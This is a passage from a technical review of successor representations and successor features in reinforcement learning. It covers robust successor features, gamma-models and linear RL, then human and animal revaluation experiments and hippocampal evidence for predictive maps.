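*Robust Successor Features* treats the dynamics in the same way as the reward. It assumes that every environment is a weighted mixture of the same basic dynamics:

T(s′|s,a) = χ(s,a,s′)·p

The vector χ describes how likely the transition is under each of the basic dynamics, and p contains the weights of those dynamics. For example, if a robot moves as intended 80% of the time and slips sideways 20% of the time, we can describe this as a mixture of "always moves as intended" and "always slips", with weights 0.8 and 0.2.

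For each action, the agent stores a table τ with a row for each of the basic dynamics and a column for each reward feature. It scores the action as p·τw, so it can change the dynamics weights p and the reward weights w separately. New reward weights apply to the whole predicted future, but new dynamics weights apply only to the first step, because the stored predictions for later steps are based on the dynamics used in training.

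The paper extends the distance-based bound for generalized policy improvement to cover this case. If the stored predictions are exact, the loss is at most

2φmax/(1 − γ) × [ minⱼ ( ‖w − wⱼ‖ + κⱼ‖wⱼ‖/(1 − γ) ) + γ‖w‖ maxⱼ κⱼ/(1 − γ)² ]

Here κⱼ bounds how much the transition probabilities differ between the new task and stored task j, on a scale from 0 to 2. The bound has two new terms. The first is small if at least one stored task has rewards and dynamics similar to those of the new task. The second is small only if every stored task has dynamics similar to the new task's, because any of them could supply the highest score. Adding a policy from a very different environment can therefore weaken the guarantee.

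The extra factors of 1/(1 − γ) make the bound very loose. Suppose γ is 0.9, φmax and the length of every weight vector are 1, and every κ is 0.1, so at most 5% of the probability in any transition has moved elsewhere. Even if the reward weights match exactly, the bound is 200. That is uninformative, because every reward in this example is between −1 and 1, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 20.

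The experiment was also small. The agent trained in four versions of a 3 × 4 grid, which combined two slip rates with two per-step penalties. The test covered 620 combinations of slip rate and penalty. On average, the agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four grids. A variant trained with varying slip rates but a fixed penalty reached 91.3%, so most of the advantage seems to come from handling changes in the dynamics.

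During the test, the agent received the true weights for both rewards and dynamics. The baseline had no input for the dynamics, and its value estimates were most accurate near the average slip rate of its training environments. This resembles the averaging that Bobrin and colleagues found. The experiment shows that an agent benefits from knowing how slippery the floor is. However, the agent didn't have to discover this itself, and the designers supplied the dynamics features.

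### Generating future states

The schemes so far either store one number for every state or reduce the future to a few averages. A *gamma-model* instead generates examples of future states. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced it as a version of the successor representation for continuous states.

If we again treat 1 − γ as the chance of stopping after each step, (1 − γ)M gives the probability of stopping in each state. A gamma-model learns to sample from this distribution. To train it, we take a recorded transition and use the next state as the target with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise, the target is a sample that the model generates from the next state. This is temporal-difference learning with a sampled future state as the target instead of a number.

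To score an action, the agent draws samples, averages their rewards and divides by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9 and 20 of 100 samples are in the kitchen, where the agent earns 1 per step and 0 elsewhere, the estimated value is 0.2/0.1 = 2. This works for any reward function the agent can calculate from a state, so nobody has to choose features in advance. But like visit counts, the samples depend on one policy.

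With γ = 0, a gamma-model is a one-step model. A larger γ lets the agent look further ahead in a single jump, and the agent can chain jumps to look further still. Janner and colleagues calculate that a one-step model needs 299 steps to cover 95% of the future, weighted by a discount factor of 0.99. By the same formula, a gamma-model with γ = 0.9 needs 29 jumps. Making fewer jumps leaves less room for errors to build up when the agent uses the model, but a larger γ also makes the model learn more from its own samples, so more errors build up during training.

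Early gamma-models had trouble predicting more than 20 to 50 steps ahead. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) extended this range more than fivefold using flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a realistic sample. The method applies the Bellman equation to the intermediate stages of this process as well as to the finished sample, which makes training less noisy.

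With models for many policies, an agent can plan in large steps. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, trained a single model that takes both the policy and the discount factor as inputs. The agent evaluates a plan such as "follow the first policy for a while, then switch to the second" by generating a state that the first policy might reach and continuing from there with the second. Ordinary one-step planning is the special case in which the agent switches after every action, and generalized policy improvement is the case in which it chooses one action and then follows a single policy.

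On long tasks, this kind of planning improved success rates by 89% relative to generalized policy improvement and by 201% relative to planning single actions with a one-step model. The one-step model had the same architecture and training procedure, so the comparison is fairly direct. In a giant maze, the best set of policies reached 42% of the goals without planning and 79% with it. Three weaker sets never reached a goal in that maze without planning, and planning raised their success rates to at most 3%. An agent can combine old policies in new ways, but those policies still have to be good enough to complete each part of the plan.

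### Replanning from a default policy

Piray and Daw's default representation, described earlier, lets an agent calculate a new policy directly from one stored table. They call the method *linear reinforcement learning*, and the penalty for departing from the default policy a *control cost*. On each step, the cost is

λ Σₐ π(a|s) log( π(a|s)/π_d(a|s) )

where π is the agent's policy, π_d is the default policy and λ sets the size of the cost. If the default policy chooses equally between two exits and the agent always takes one of them, the cost is λ log 2, or about 0.69 with λ = 1.

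For λ = 1, the linear equation for the best values is

exp(V) = DP exp(r)

Here r lists the rewards at the end points, P contains the probabilities of moving to each end point in one step under the default policy, and D is the stored table, which stays the same when r changes.

Piray and Daw showed that an agent can keep the same table for new destinations. In a maze of 100 squares, it found the shortest path between every pair of squares, with only a small correction to make each destination an end point. The matrix identity for blocked passages also works for D, and with D the corrected table is enough for replanning. If A is blocked, B holds 6 and C holds 5, going left is now worth about 6, ignoring discounting, because the values already reflect the agent's turn to B.

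The control cost can distort decisions when a goal lies behind many choices. Suppose a reward of 10 lies behind twenty two-way junctions and every other route ends with no reward. With λ = 1, the control cost of always choosing correctly is about 13.9, which is more than the reward, and the agent picks the correct turn at the first junction only about 51% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the total control cost is about 1.4, and the agent almost always chooses correctly. A smaller λ brings the solution closer to that of the original problem, but it doesn't fix the method's problems with chance outcomes.

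The default policy can be random, or it can slowly adapt to what the agent usually does, which reduces the penalty for familiar actions. Piray and Daw trained a default policy on one goal in an environment with four rooms. The agent then did better than one with a random default when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when the goal moved to another room, because it still tended to enter the old room first.

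## Experiments on how people and animals adapt to changed rewards and routes

Psychologists use *revaluation* tests to infer a person's or a rat's predictions from behaviour, because they can't read them directly as they can from an artificial agent's tables or networks. In these tests, they change the rewards or the routes after learning and observe which choices change in response.

Participants first learn routes from start to end. The experimenter then changes something near the end and lets participants experience only that part, before they choose at the start again. If they had travelled the whole route after the change, even a learner that stores only values could have updated those values, so we could infer little from a good choice about what the learner stores.

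### What each kind of learner predicts

Suppose the three-room maze holds rewards of 3 in A, 0 in B and 5 in C. A trained agent goes right to C, and it would turn to A if it ever went left. We can make left the better choice at the start in three ways. In *reward revaluation*, the reward in A rises to 12. In *policy revaluation*, the reward in B rises to 12, so the agent also needs a different turn at the junction. In *transition revaluation*, rooms A and C trade places, so the turn that led to A now leads to C, and the corridor that led to C now leads to A.

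| What the agent stores | Reward revaluation | Policy revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | Stays right | Stays right | Stays right |
| Visit counts from its trained policy | Switches to left | Stays right | Stays right |
| Visit counts from random behaviour | Switches to left | Switches to left | Stays right |
| One-step model, used for planning | Switches to left | Switches to left | Switches to left |

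With γ = 0.9, the trained agent predicts 0.9 visits to A and none to B after going left. A reward of 12 in A raises its score for Left from 2.7 to 10.8, above the 4.5 for Right, while the same reward in B leaves the score at 2.7. An agent whose counts come from random moves predicts 0.45 visits to each room, so that reward in either room lifts Left above Right. Neither agent's counts reflect that the rooms have traded places, because neither agent has walked there from the start since the change.

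The three tests match the three meanings of "changing the goal" introduced at the beginning: scoring old behaviour, finding new behaviour and coping with a changed environment.

### The gap between reward and transition revaluation

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) gave people tests of this kind in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. In the first experiment, 58 people watched two sequences of three images, numbered here 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. One sequence ended in a larger reward than the other, and people indicated which starting image they preferred.

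They then watched shortened sequences that began with image 3 or 4. In the reward condition, the two sequences swapped rewards. In the transition condition, images 5 and 6 kept their rewards, but image 3 now led to 6 and image 4 led to 5. After either change, the starting image that had led to the larger reward now led to the smaller one. Momennejad and colleagues measured how much people's preferences changed, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal.

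The average was 0.52 after the reward change and 0.45 after the transition change. The gap is small but statistically significant.

No single strategy from the table fits these numbers. A learner that stores only values would score 0 in both conditions, and a perfect planner would score 1 in both. A successor learner would adapt to the reward change but score 0 after the transition change, because it never saw image 1 lead to image 6. Mixing stored values with planning would give the same score, between 0 and 1, in both conditions. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine successor predictions with planning.

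The successor part of this mixture could be small. If both strategies handle reward changes equally well and only planning handles transition changes, planning accounts for about 87% of the adjustment (0.45/0.52).

A planner could also produce the gap between reward and transition revaluation if it learned new transitions more slowly than new rewards. Policy revaluation can distinguish the two explanations because only the rewards change. Such a planner should do as well as in reward revaluation, but a successor learner that still uses the state visit counts from its trained policy should fail. Momennejad and colleagues added this condition in a second experiment, in which people chose their own paths. People did worse at both policy and transition revaluation than at reward revaluation, which favours the successor explanation.

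### Interference from old memories

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, reproduce the gap in the first experiment without a separate table of visit counts. Their model stores each image as a separate memory, together with the reward and a *context*, which is a running average of earlier images that gives recent ones more weight. To judge a starting image, the model retrieves memories that match the current image and context, adds the reward it finds, updates the context and repeats.

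After the transition change, the model has old memories in which image 5 follows image 3 and new ones in which image 6 does. Only the old memories have a context that includes image 1, because the shortened sequences that produced the new ones began with image 3. When the model starts from image 1 and reaches image 3, its context matches the old memories slightly better, so it sometimes retrieves the wrong continuation. A reward change doesn't cause this interference because the remembered order of the images is still correct.

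The model scored 0.52 after reward changes and 0.34 after transition changes, so it matched people in the first condition but showed a larger gap between the two conditions than people did. It also explains why people fall short of a complete reversal even when only rewards change, since memories of the old rewards remain available. The model partly overlaps with the successor account, because its contexts record discounted past visits, much as successor counts record discounted future ones. Giallanza and colleagues simulated only the reward and transition conditions, so their result doesn't explain why people also had trouble with policy revaluation.

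People may also combine separately learned facts before they choose. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* investigates this, drawing on the Dyna agents described earlier, which learn from replayed experience. A person who replays the new transitions during a pause could correct some stored counts or values without walking the route again. Good performance after a transition change therefore doesn't prove that someone planned when choosing.

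### A larger test with 520 drinkers

A much larger experiment did not reproduce the policy result. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants moved through environments with ten rooms and four possible paths. Half looked for cash in virtual apartments, and the other half collected drinks in virtual bars.

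In each environment, participants made 24 trips from the start. The first four trips took them along every path once, and after that they chose freely. They then made nine trips that began in later rooms, where the rewards or transitions had changed. Finally, they chose from the start five times without seeing the outcome.

Low-risk drinkers in the apartments adapted well to reward changes but hardly at all to transition changes. The estimated odds of switching paths were about 1,200 times higher after a reward change. After a transition change, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. This contrast is much sharper than the gap between 0.52 and 0.45.

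But participants did just as well at policy revaluation as at reward revaluation. A successor learner using counts from its trained policy should have failed at policy revaluation, unless it had often taken the neglected path during training. Participants had chosen that path on only about 1% of learning trips, and those who chose it more often did not have a larger advantage in policy revaluation over transition revaluation.

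Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. One is the planner that learns transitions slowly. The other is a successor learner that forms its counts during the first four trips, when it takes every path equally often, and keeps them while its policy improves. Because these counts resemble those of a random policy, they give only an average over later choices. That average could still reveal the new reward, because the new reward was larger than any available before.

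The random-policy account fitted the choices slightly better. The best model mixed cached values with random-policy counts for only four late steps of the task. It averaged 126 across all participants, compared with 131 for a mixture of cached values and slow-transition planning, where lower scores mean a better fit. Musial and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they acknowledge that their data can't rule out the planning account.

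Musial and colleagues also point to response times. Participants took about 552 milliseconds to choose after a transition change, compared with 599 after a reward change and 616 after a policy change. They argue that a planner would still have to work through the route after a transition change, whereas a successor learner would find the choice easy because its rewards and relevant counts had not changed. However, a planner that had barely registered the new transitions would also find the choice easy, so the response times are weak evidence against planning. A better test would give people more experience of the changed rooms before they return to the start. That would improve a planner's choices, but not those of a successor learner that never travelled the whole route.

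Both studies found that people adapt more readily to new rewards than to new routes, but their results differ for rewards that call for a new policy. The forced trips may explain the difference, because they gave everyone equal early experience of paths that a trained policy would later avoid. If so, people's ability to pursue a new goal depends partly on what they explored before they settled on the old one.

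Musial and colleagues ran the experiment because *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* had proposed that a successor representation that no longer updates could underlie addictive behaviour. High-risk drinkers did not rely on successor predictions more than low-risk drinkers did. Both groups adapted less flexibly in the bars than in the apartments. In the bars, the odds of switching after a reward change were about 9 times those after a transition change, compared with 73 times in the apartments. Participants had learned the original paths equally well in both settings, so lower motivation is an unlikely explanation. Their choices in the bars were consistent with a greater reliance on cached values.

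### Reusing old solutions for new goals

Revaluation tests usually change one goal into another. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) instead gave people a series of goals. Participants made two choices in a row to reach outcomes with several features, and the value of those features changed between tasks. The researchers compared a strategy that applies old policies and known features to new rewards, as generalized policy improvement (GPI) does, with one that estimates values for a new task from similar tasks. They found evidence that people reuse old policies, although a minority seemed to rely on similarity between tasks.

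Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, looked for this kind of reuse in the brain. While in a scanner, 38 people played a game in which they chose one of four cities. Each city held fixed amounts of three kinds of gem, and on each trial people saw the gems' current prices before choosing. The gems were the features and their prices were the reward weights.

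During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The test used new prices that made one of the other two cities slightly better. For example, with prices of 2, −1 and −1, the four cities earned 80, −90, 90 and −100, where the first and last were the cities that had been best in training. A person who reuses old solutions should choose the first city, while someone who compares all four should choose the third. People received no feedback on test trials, so they couldn't learn the new best choice by trial and error.

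Participants chose one of the two cities that had been best earlier on 69% of test trials, compared with 50% for random choice. On those trials, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. Their average reward was 147 per trial. Choosing at random would have earned 77, always choosing the better of those two cities 165, and always choosing the best city overall 180.

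The match with GPI depends on assuming that people retrieve only the solutions that worked in training, which is the version Hall-McMaster and colleagues tested. In the form proposed by Barreto and colleagues, GPI scores every action under every stored policy. Each action in this game ends the trial, so its score is the same under every policy. An agent that remembered all four cities would therefore choose the best one, as a planner would. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that a game with only one decision per trial can't separate their version of GPI from planning with incomplete memory. People who remembered the losing cities less accurately did reuse old winners more often, which fits the planning explanation.

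About half of the participants fully matched the model's predictions, and the rest did so only partly. In one of the four test tasks, choices split evenly between the better old winner and the best city. Participants could have produced this pattern by comparing new prices with similar old ones. They also lost only 10 to 20 points per trial through reuse, and might have considered all four cities if the difference had been larger.

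To see which cities people had in mind, Hall-McMaster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the brain activity associated with each city, then applied it to the test trials. Random guessing would give each city a probability of 25%. In the occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in vision, the classifier gave the better old winner 28.1%, significantly more than it gave the city that was now best. The signal was present as soon as the cities appeared on the screen. Because the scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind brain activity, people had probably begun to retrieve the old solutions after seeing the prices but before the cities appeared. Participants with a stronger signal also reused the better old winner more often.

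Evidence from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people adjust their actions to the context, was weaker. The better old winner received 25.9% there, but the effect disappeared when Hall-McMaster and colleagues excluded trials on which people chose that city, so the activity might have reflected people's choices rather than the options they were considering.

If people calculate a city's worth from its gems, their brain activity should also contain information about the gem numbers. Hall-McMaster and colleagues expected to find this information in the orbitofrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, but they found it in none of the four regions they examined. This is weak evidence against the model, because they had trained the number classifier on a different task, and in the medial temporal lobe it had not worked reliably even on that task.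 Still, the brain data give stronger evidence that people reuse old choices than that they use successor features to calculate a city's worth.

### Exploring before there is a goal

Animals that have already explored a place learn more quickly to reach a reward that later appears there. This effect, called latent learning, was one motive for Dayan's early work.

How much faster rats learn after exploring depends on how they explored. Karn and Munn ended some rats' exploration each time the rats reached the empty place that would later hold the reward. They let other rats explore for the same length of time, but removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest.

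Sutherland and Linggard found a related effect in rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had previously found the platform in the correct place learned quickly. Rats that had found it in the wrong place were initially slower than rats trained in another room, but overtook them after learning the correct location. The earlier experience had therefore misled these rats about the goal but taught them something useful about the surroundings.

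Successor counts could explain both effects, because they depend on how the animal moved while learning them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) simulated agents that explored without reward for 50 trials and then searched for a reward for 50 more. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had explored freely, explored toward the wrong place or not explored at all. One-way doors also helped, because they kept agents from retracing their steps and made the counts easier to learn.

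Part of this advantage may come from how the simulation treated the goal box. When exploration ended at a goal, Menezes and colleagues also had the agent replay staying there, to represent the time that rats spent confined in the box. This directly raises the expected visits to that place. The simulation shows that successor counts can produce the pattern seen in rats, but a rat could also gain an advantage just by remembering the goal box well.

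### Rats and people in the same changing maze

People do poorly when routes change and they have to judge them from the start without travelling them again. In ordinary navigation, they can walk the new route and correct their predictions. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared nine rats in a real maze with 18 people in a virtual copy. The maze had 100 squares and a fixed, hidden goal. The experimenters removed squares to force detours and put squares back to create shortcuts. Each participant faced 25 layouts, with ten trials from different starting points in each.

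People reached the goal more often than rats and took shorter routes, but the two species tended to visit the same parts of the maze. De Cothi and colleagues then moved three artificial agents along each participant's path and calculated how likely each agent was to make the same moves. The successor agent matched best on 70% of human trials and 60% of rat trials. An agent that stored only values matched worst overall because it kept returning to routes that no longer worked.

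This is compatible with the poor results in transition revaluation because participants experienced each new layout from several starting points, so a successor learner could update its counts. In the simulations, the successor agent at first made the same kinds of mistakes as the value-storing agent, but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

The planner was the most successful of the three agents and generally reached the goal more often than people or rats, especially in the first five trials of a new layout. The successor agent could therefore have fit their behavior better partly because its mistakes were more like theirs. A planner that searched imperfectly or learned new gaps slowly might also have matched people and rats well. People's routes resembled the planner's in some respects during the early trials, which again suggests that people use more than one strategy.

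### Hunger, thirst and salt

Animals' goals also change with their bodily needs. In one series of experiments, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar juice and another signalled very salty water. Researchers then put the rats, for the first time, into a state that mimicked salt deprivation. The rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in this new state. A learner with a single cached value for each lever would have kept avoiding the salt lever until it learned, by tasting salt again, that salt was now rewarding.

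Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a separate value for each kind of reward. The animal learns how much food, water or salt to expect in each situation, then adds up the predictions, weighted by its current needs:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

V₁ could be the expected discounted amount of food and m₁ the animal's current hunger. Suppose a lever predicts one unit of salt. If the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 without new learning. Quantities like V₁ are successor features in which each feature is a kind of reward and the weights are the animal's needs.

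Planning or a successor representation, which is a full table of visit counts, could also explain the rats' behaviour, but Millidge and colleagues argue that their model is simpler. On a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 108 values, while a successor representation stores 1,296 counts. They also note that fruit flies adjust their behaviour to their needs without a cortex, where researchers usually locate planning and successor representations.

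Like other successor features, these values can't account for an outcome the animal has stored no predictions about. They also depend on the animal's past behaviour. The salt experiment didn't test this dependence because the rats only had to approach a lever.

The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons, which signal the difference between expected and received reward, respond more to some kinds of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw images predicting juice or banana. Besides signalling how much the monkey valued the reward, some neurons responded more strongly to images predicting banana and others to images predicting juice. The data came from 19 neurons in one animal, and Millidge and colleagues present the analysis as a preliminary test.

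## Successor-like activity in the hippocampus

Choices alone rarely show whether a person or animal stores anything like M, because a planner with an imperfect memory can often make the same choices. Brain recordings offer a more direct test, and most come from the *hippocampus*, a structure important for memory and navigation. It contains *place cells*, neurons that fire mainly when the animal is in one place, called the cell's *place field*. As a rat crosses a room, different place cells fire one after another, so an experimenter can work out the rat's position from their activity. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains *grid cells*, each of which fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

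Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* that a place cell signals how soon and how often the animal will visit the cell's preferred place. The traditional view is that the cell signals where the animal is now.

### Place fields as columns of M

In this theory, each place cell represents one state. When the animal is in state s, the activity of all the cells together gives the row of M for s. The activity of a single cell as the animal moves around gives the column of M for that cell's state, and this column is the cell's place field. Stachenfeld and colleagues count the current state as a visit, so a cell fires most strongly in its own state.

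Suppose an animal always runs from left to right along a track with six positions, and γ is 0.5. The first row of the table gives the predicted activity of the cell for position 4. In the second row, position 4 holds a reward and the animal stays there for five steps on average.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal runs straight through | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
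| Animal lingers at position 4 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |

The field stretches back toward the start of the track and stops abruptly after position 4, because an animal that has passed that position won't return to it. Experimenters had already found this kind of backward skew in animals that ran repeatedly along a track in one direction. If the animal ran both ways equally often, the field would extend on both sides of position 4.

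In an open room with random movement, a column of M is a round hump, much like the field of a cell that responds to straight-line distance. A wall cuts the hump off, because the animal can't quickly get from one side to the other. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that a code based on walking distance also predicts this cutoff. But neither straight-line distance nor walking distance depends on which way the animal usually runs, so neither explains the skew.

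A new reward should not change any place field immediately, since M contains no rewards. The fields should change gradually as the animal changes its behaviour, as in the second row of the table. Stachenfeld and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Hollup and others in which animals swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. More place fields were centred in the segment with the platform than in any other, and the segment just before it had the second most. The theory can explain this pattern, but it also predicts larger fields near the platform. In the table, the cell's activity exceeds 0.2 at four positions instead of three when the animal lingers. The recorded fields were about the same size everywhere, and Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their account of reward is incomplete.

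The theory also applies to states that aren't places. In one brain-imaging study, people watched sequences of abstract images, and images with similar successors evoked similar activity in the hippocampus. In another, people moved around a virtual city with teleporters. Objects evoked more similar activity if their locations were close together on the map, and also if travel between them was quick. M predicts the effect of travel time, but any memory that links things a person meets in quick succession would also produce it.

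### Grid cells as eigenvectors of M

Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that grid cells hold a compressed version of M, built from its eigenvectors, which are also the eigenvectors of the transition matrix T. Changing γ changes how much each eigenvector contributes to M but not the eigenvectors themselves, so one set of grid cells could support place cells with both short and long horizons. In an open room, the eigenvectors are waves that rise and fall regularly across the floor. An animal could also use them to remove noise from a partly learned M by keeping the long waves and discarding the short ones, which are mostly noise.

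The theory predicts that grid patterns depend on the shape of the room, because walls affect how an animal can move. Both the eigenvectors and real grids tend to line up with the walls in square rooms, while their orientation varies more in circular rooms. In a trapezoidal room, the patterns in the left and right halves differ more than in a square room.

The match is worse in rectangular rooms, where an eigenvector can have one spacing along the length of the room and another across its width. Real grids have about the same spacing in every direction. Dordek and colleagues obtained grid-like patterns by compressing the activity of simulated place cells, and the patterns became more hexagonal and evenly spaced when they ruled out negative values. A similar constraint might improve the eigenvectors' match to real grids. But their simulated place cells had plain round fields that contained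 no predictions, so a hexagonal grid is weak evidence that the brain stores M.

### Predicting the next dot in a sequence

Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, tested whether seeing part of a familiar sequence activates the brain's representation of the rest. Thirty-five people looked at the centre of a screen while four dots, A, B, C and D, flashed in quick succession at different places around it. After about 500 repetitions, some trials showed only one dot. If B appears alone, a successor code predicts activity for C, weaker activity for D and none for A. A memory that only links dots that appear together predicts equal activity for all three missing dots.

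The primary visual cortex, V1, is laid out like a map of the visual field, so Ekman and colleagues could measure activity at the spot where a missing dot would have registered. Activity was clearly higher for dots that normally came later in the sequence than for those that came earlier. The successor model fitted the V1 data better than the simple co-occurrence model, though not by much (p = 0.028).

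The best-fitting γ averaged 0.14, so the predicted activity for a dot two steps ahead was only 14% of that for the next dot. With such a short horizon, M is hard to distinguish from a chain of associations in which each dot cues the next. Ekman and colleagues did not test such a chain, since the associations in their rival model had no direction and did not weaken with distance.

The hippocampus has no such detailed map of the visual field, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize its activity patterns for eight dot positions. The classifier was right 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signal was weak, but it was still stronger for later dots than for earlier ones (p = 0.009). In a further analysis, the signal faded with distance in time toward both the past and the future, whereas successor counts for a one-way sequence include only future dots.

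The effect was absent in V2, the next visual area. People with stronger predictions in V1 did not have stronger ones in the hippocampus, so it is unclear whether one region supplies predictions to the other. The experiment shows that the brain anticipates a learned sequence, but it doesn't test how the brain uses predictions to pursue goals, because the dots carried no reward and people did not choose between them.

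### Longer predictions in the subiculum

Most recordings of place cells come from a part of the hippocampus called CA1, which sends its output to the *subiculum*. Some cells in the subiculum fire along walls and others fire in corners. The established explanation for the cells that fire along walls is that they are *boundary vector cells*, which respond when there is a wall at a certain distance in a certain direction.

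Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, explain both kinds of cell by the way rats and mice run along walls and rest in corners. Because of this behaviour, an animal in one corner will probably be in the next one soon. Bennett and colleagues simulated 400 place cells, used them as features, and learned successor features from the recorded paths of real animals. Many of the resulting fields stretched along walls, and some covered several corners.

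Bennett and colleagues compared these fields with recordings of 1,285 subiculum cells. By the same criterion, 41% of the real cells and 36% of the successor features counted as boundary cells. In a square box, 7% of the real cells and 5% of the successor features counted as corner cells, while none of the simulated place cells did. To compare whole populations, they divided the floor into nine parts and measured how similar the firing was in each pair of parts. The pattern of similarities in the successor features had a correlation of 0.89 with the pattern in the real cells. The correlation was 0.79 for the place cells and 0.85 for successor features learned from random paths, so using the animals' actual movement habits improved the fit.

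Bennett and colleagues also varied γ to see how far ahead each region predicts. Their model took 10 to 12 steps per second. The best value for the subiculum was about 0.995, which corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 200 steps, or roughly 20 seconds. For CA1 it was about 0.9, or roughly one second. In rats, the subiculum may therefore contain predictions over a much longer period than CA1, the region for which most researchers had proposed the theory.

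In CA1, the successor features did not fit significantly better than plain place cells (0.85 compared with 0.81), and random paths did as well as real ones. This is disappointing for the theory but not decisive, because a successor feature with a one-second horizon differs little from the place cell it is built from, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

The comparison with boundary vector cells depends on how we set up the boundary vector model. Real boundary cells mostly respond to nearby walls, and their preferred directions cluster at right angles to the walls. The successor model reproduces both patterns. Bennett and colleagues gave their boundary vector cells evenly spread distances and directions, which is the usual choice. A model with more cells tuned to nearby walls would also match, but it wouldn't explain why the cells are distributed that way. In one version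 of the successor model, Bennett and colleagues passed the features through two stages of prediction, one with the horizon of CA1 and one with that of the subiculum. Of the resulting cells, 72% were boundary cells and 18% were corner cells, far more than in the real subiculum.

### How neurons could learn M

An artificial agent can learn M by comparing successive predictions, but a brain has to learn it by changing the connections between neurons. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a connection strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weakens if it fires just after. The connection changes only if the two spikes occur within tens of milliseconds of each other, but an animal may take seconds to walk from one place field to another.

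George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, show how the hippocampal *theta* rhythm, which has about ten cycles per second, could bridge this gap. When an animal enters a place cell's field, the cell fires late in each theta cycle, then progressively earlier as the animal crosses the field, a pattern called *phase precession*. Within each cycle, cells for places the animal is leaving therefore fire before cells for places it is approaching. The cells fire in the order of the places along the animal's path, and close enough together in time for the connections to change.

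George and colleagues simulated an animal running around a 5-metre loop for 30 minutes. With phase precession, the connections that developed between two layers of place cells explained 87% of the variance in an M learned by temporal differences. Without it, they explained 63% and took 11.5 minutes instead of 2.5 to reach a moderate match. Phase precession mattered less when the simulated animal ran back and forth, because it had no consistent direction of travel. Some connections in the model switched between exciting and inhibiting the receiving cell, which real neurons don't do, though George and colleagues suggest additional inhibitory cells could fix this.

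Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, use a different rule, in which paired spikes strengthen a connection and every spike of the sending cell weakens it in proportion to the connection's strength. They prove that the connections converge to M. While the animal walks slowly, the rule updates each prediction using the next one, as in ordinary temporal-difference learning. During *replay*, which often happens while the animal is resting, place cells fire in rapid sequence as if it were running a route. The same rule then updates the connections using the whole sequence at once, which speeds up early learning. Replaying routes the animal has never walked can also add shortcuts to M.

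Both rules produce an M that depends on the animal's habits. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, studied a rule that ignores which of two cells fired first. This rule learns successor counts for an equal mix of the transitions the animal experienced and the same transitions in reverse. If an animal always runs clockwise around a ring, this M weights both directions equally, and it would be the same if the animal had always run anticlockwise.

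When an agent changes goals, the symmetric rule reduces the old policy's influence on M but doesn't eliminate it, because the counts still depend on where the agent spent its time. In simulations by Keck and colleagues, an agent with the symmetric M did better than one with the ordinary M at reaching a new target without relearning M. The ordinary M worked better in environments where moves could not be undone, because there the symmetric rule predicts impossible moves.

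The brain may use both rules. Earlier work found that connections within CA3, the region that feeds CA1, can strengthen regardless of which cell fires first, whereas the strengthening of connections from CA3 to CA1 usually depends on the order. In the model, repeated runs along a track shifted the fields in CA3 less than those in CA1, as in recordings. These simulations show that realistic connections could learn M, but they start with place cells positioned by the modeller and don't show whether the real hippocampus learns M in any of these ways.

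### Dopamine as an error signal for features

Temporal-difference learning needs an error signal, and dopamine neurons provide one for reward. A successor learner needs a separate error for each state or feature. Some neuroscientists have therefore proposed that dopamine also signals errors in predicting features. If so, dopamine neurons would respond to an unexpected flavour or location even if it was worth as much as the expected one.

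A single number can't identify which of many predictions was wrong. Either different dopamine neurons would have to respond to different features, or the regions receiving the signal would have to separate a mixture. The monkey recordings reanalysed by Millidge and colleagues, in which some neurons favoured juice and others banana, fit the first possibility. But juice and banana are both rewards, so the recordings don't show that dopamine neurons signal errors about things an animal has no reason to want. An agent prepared for any goal would need to learn about those things too.

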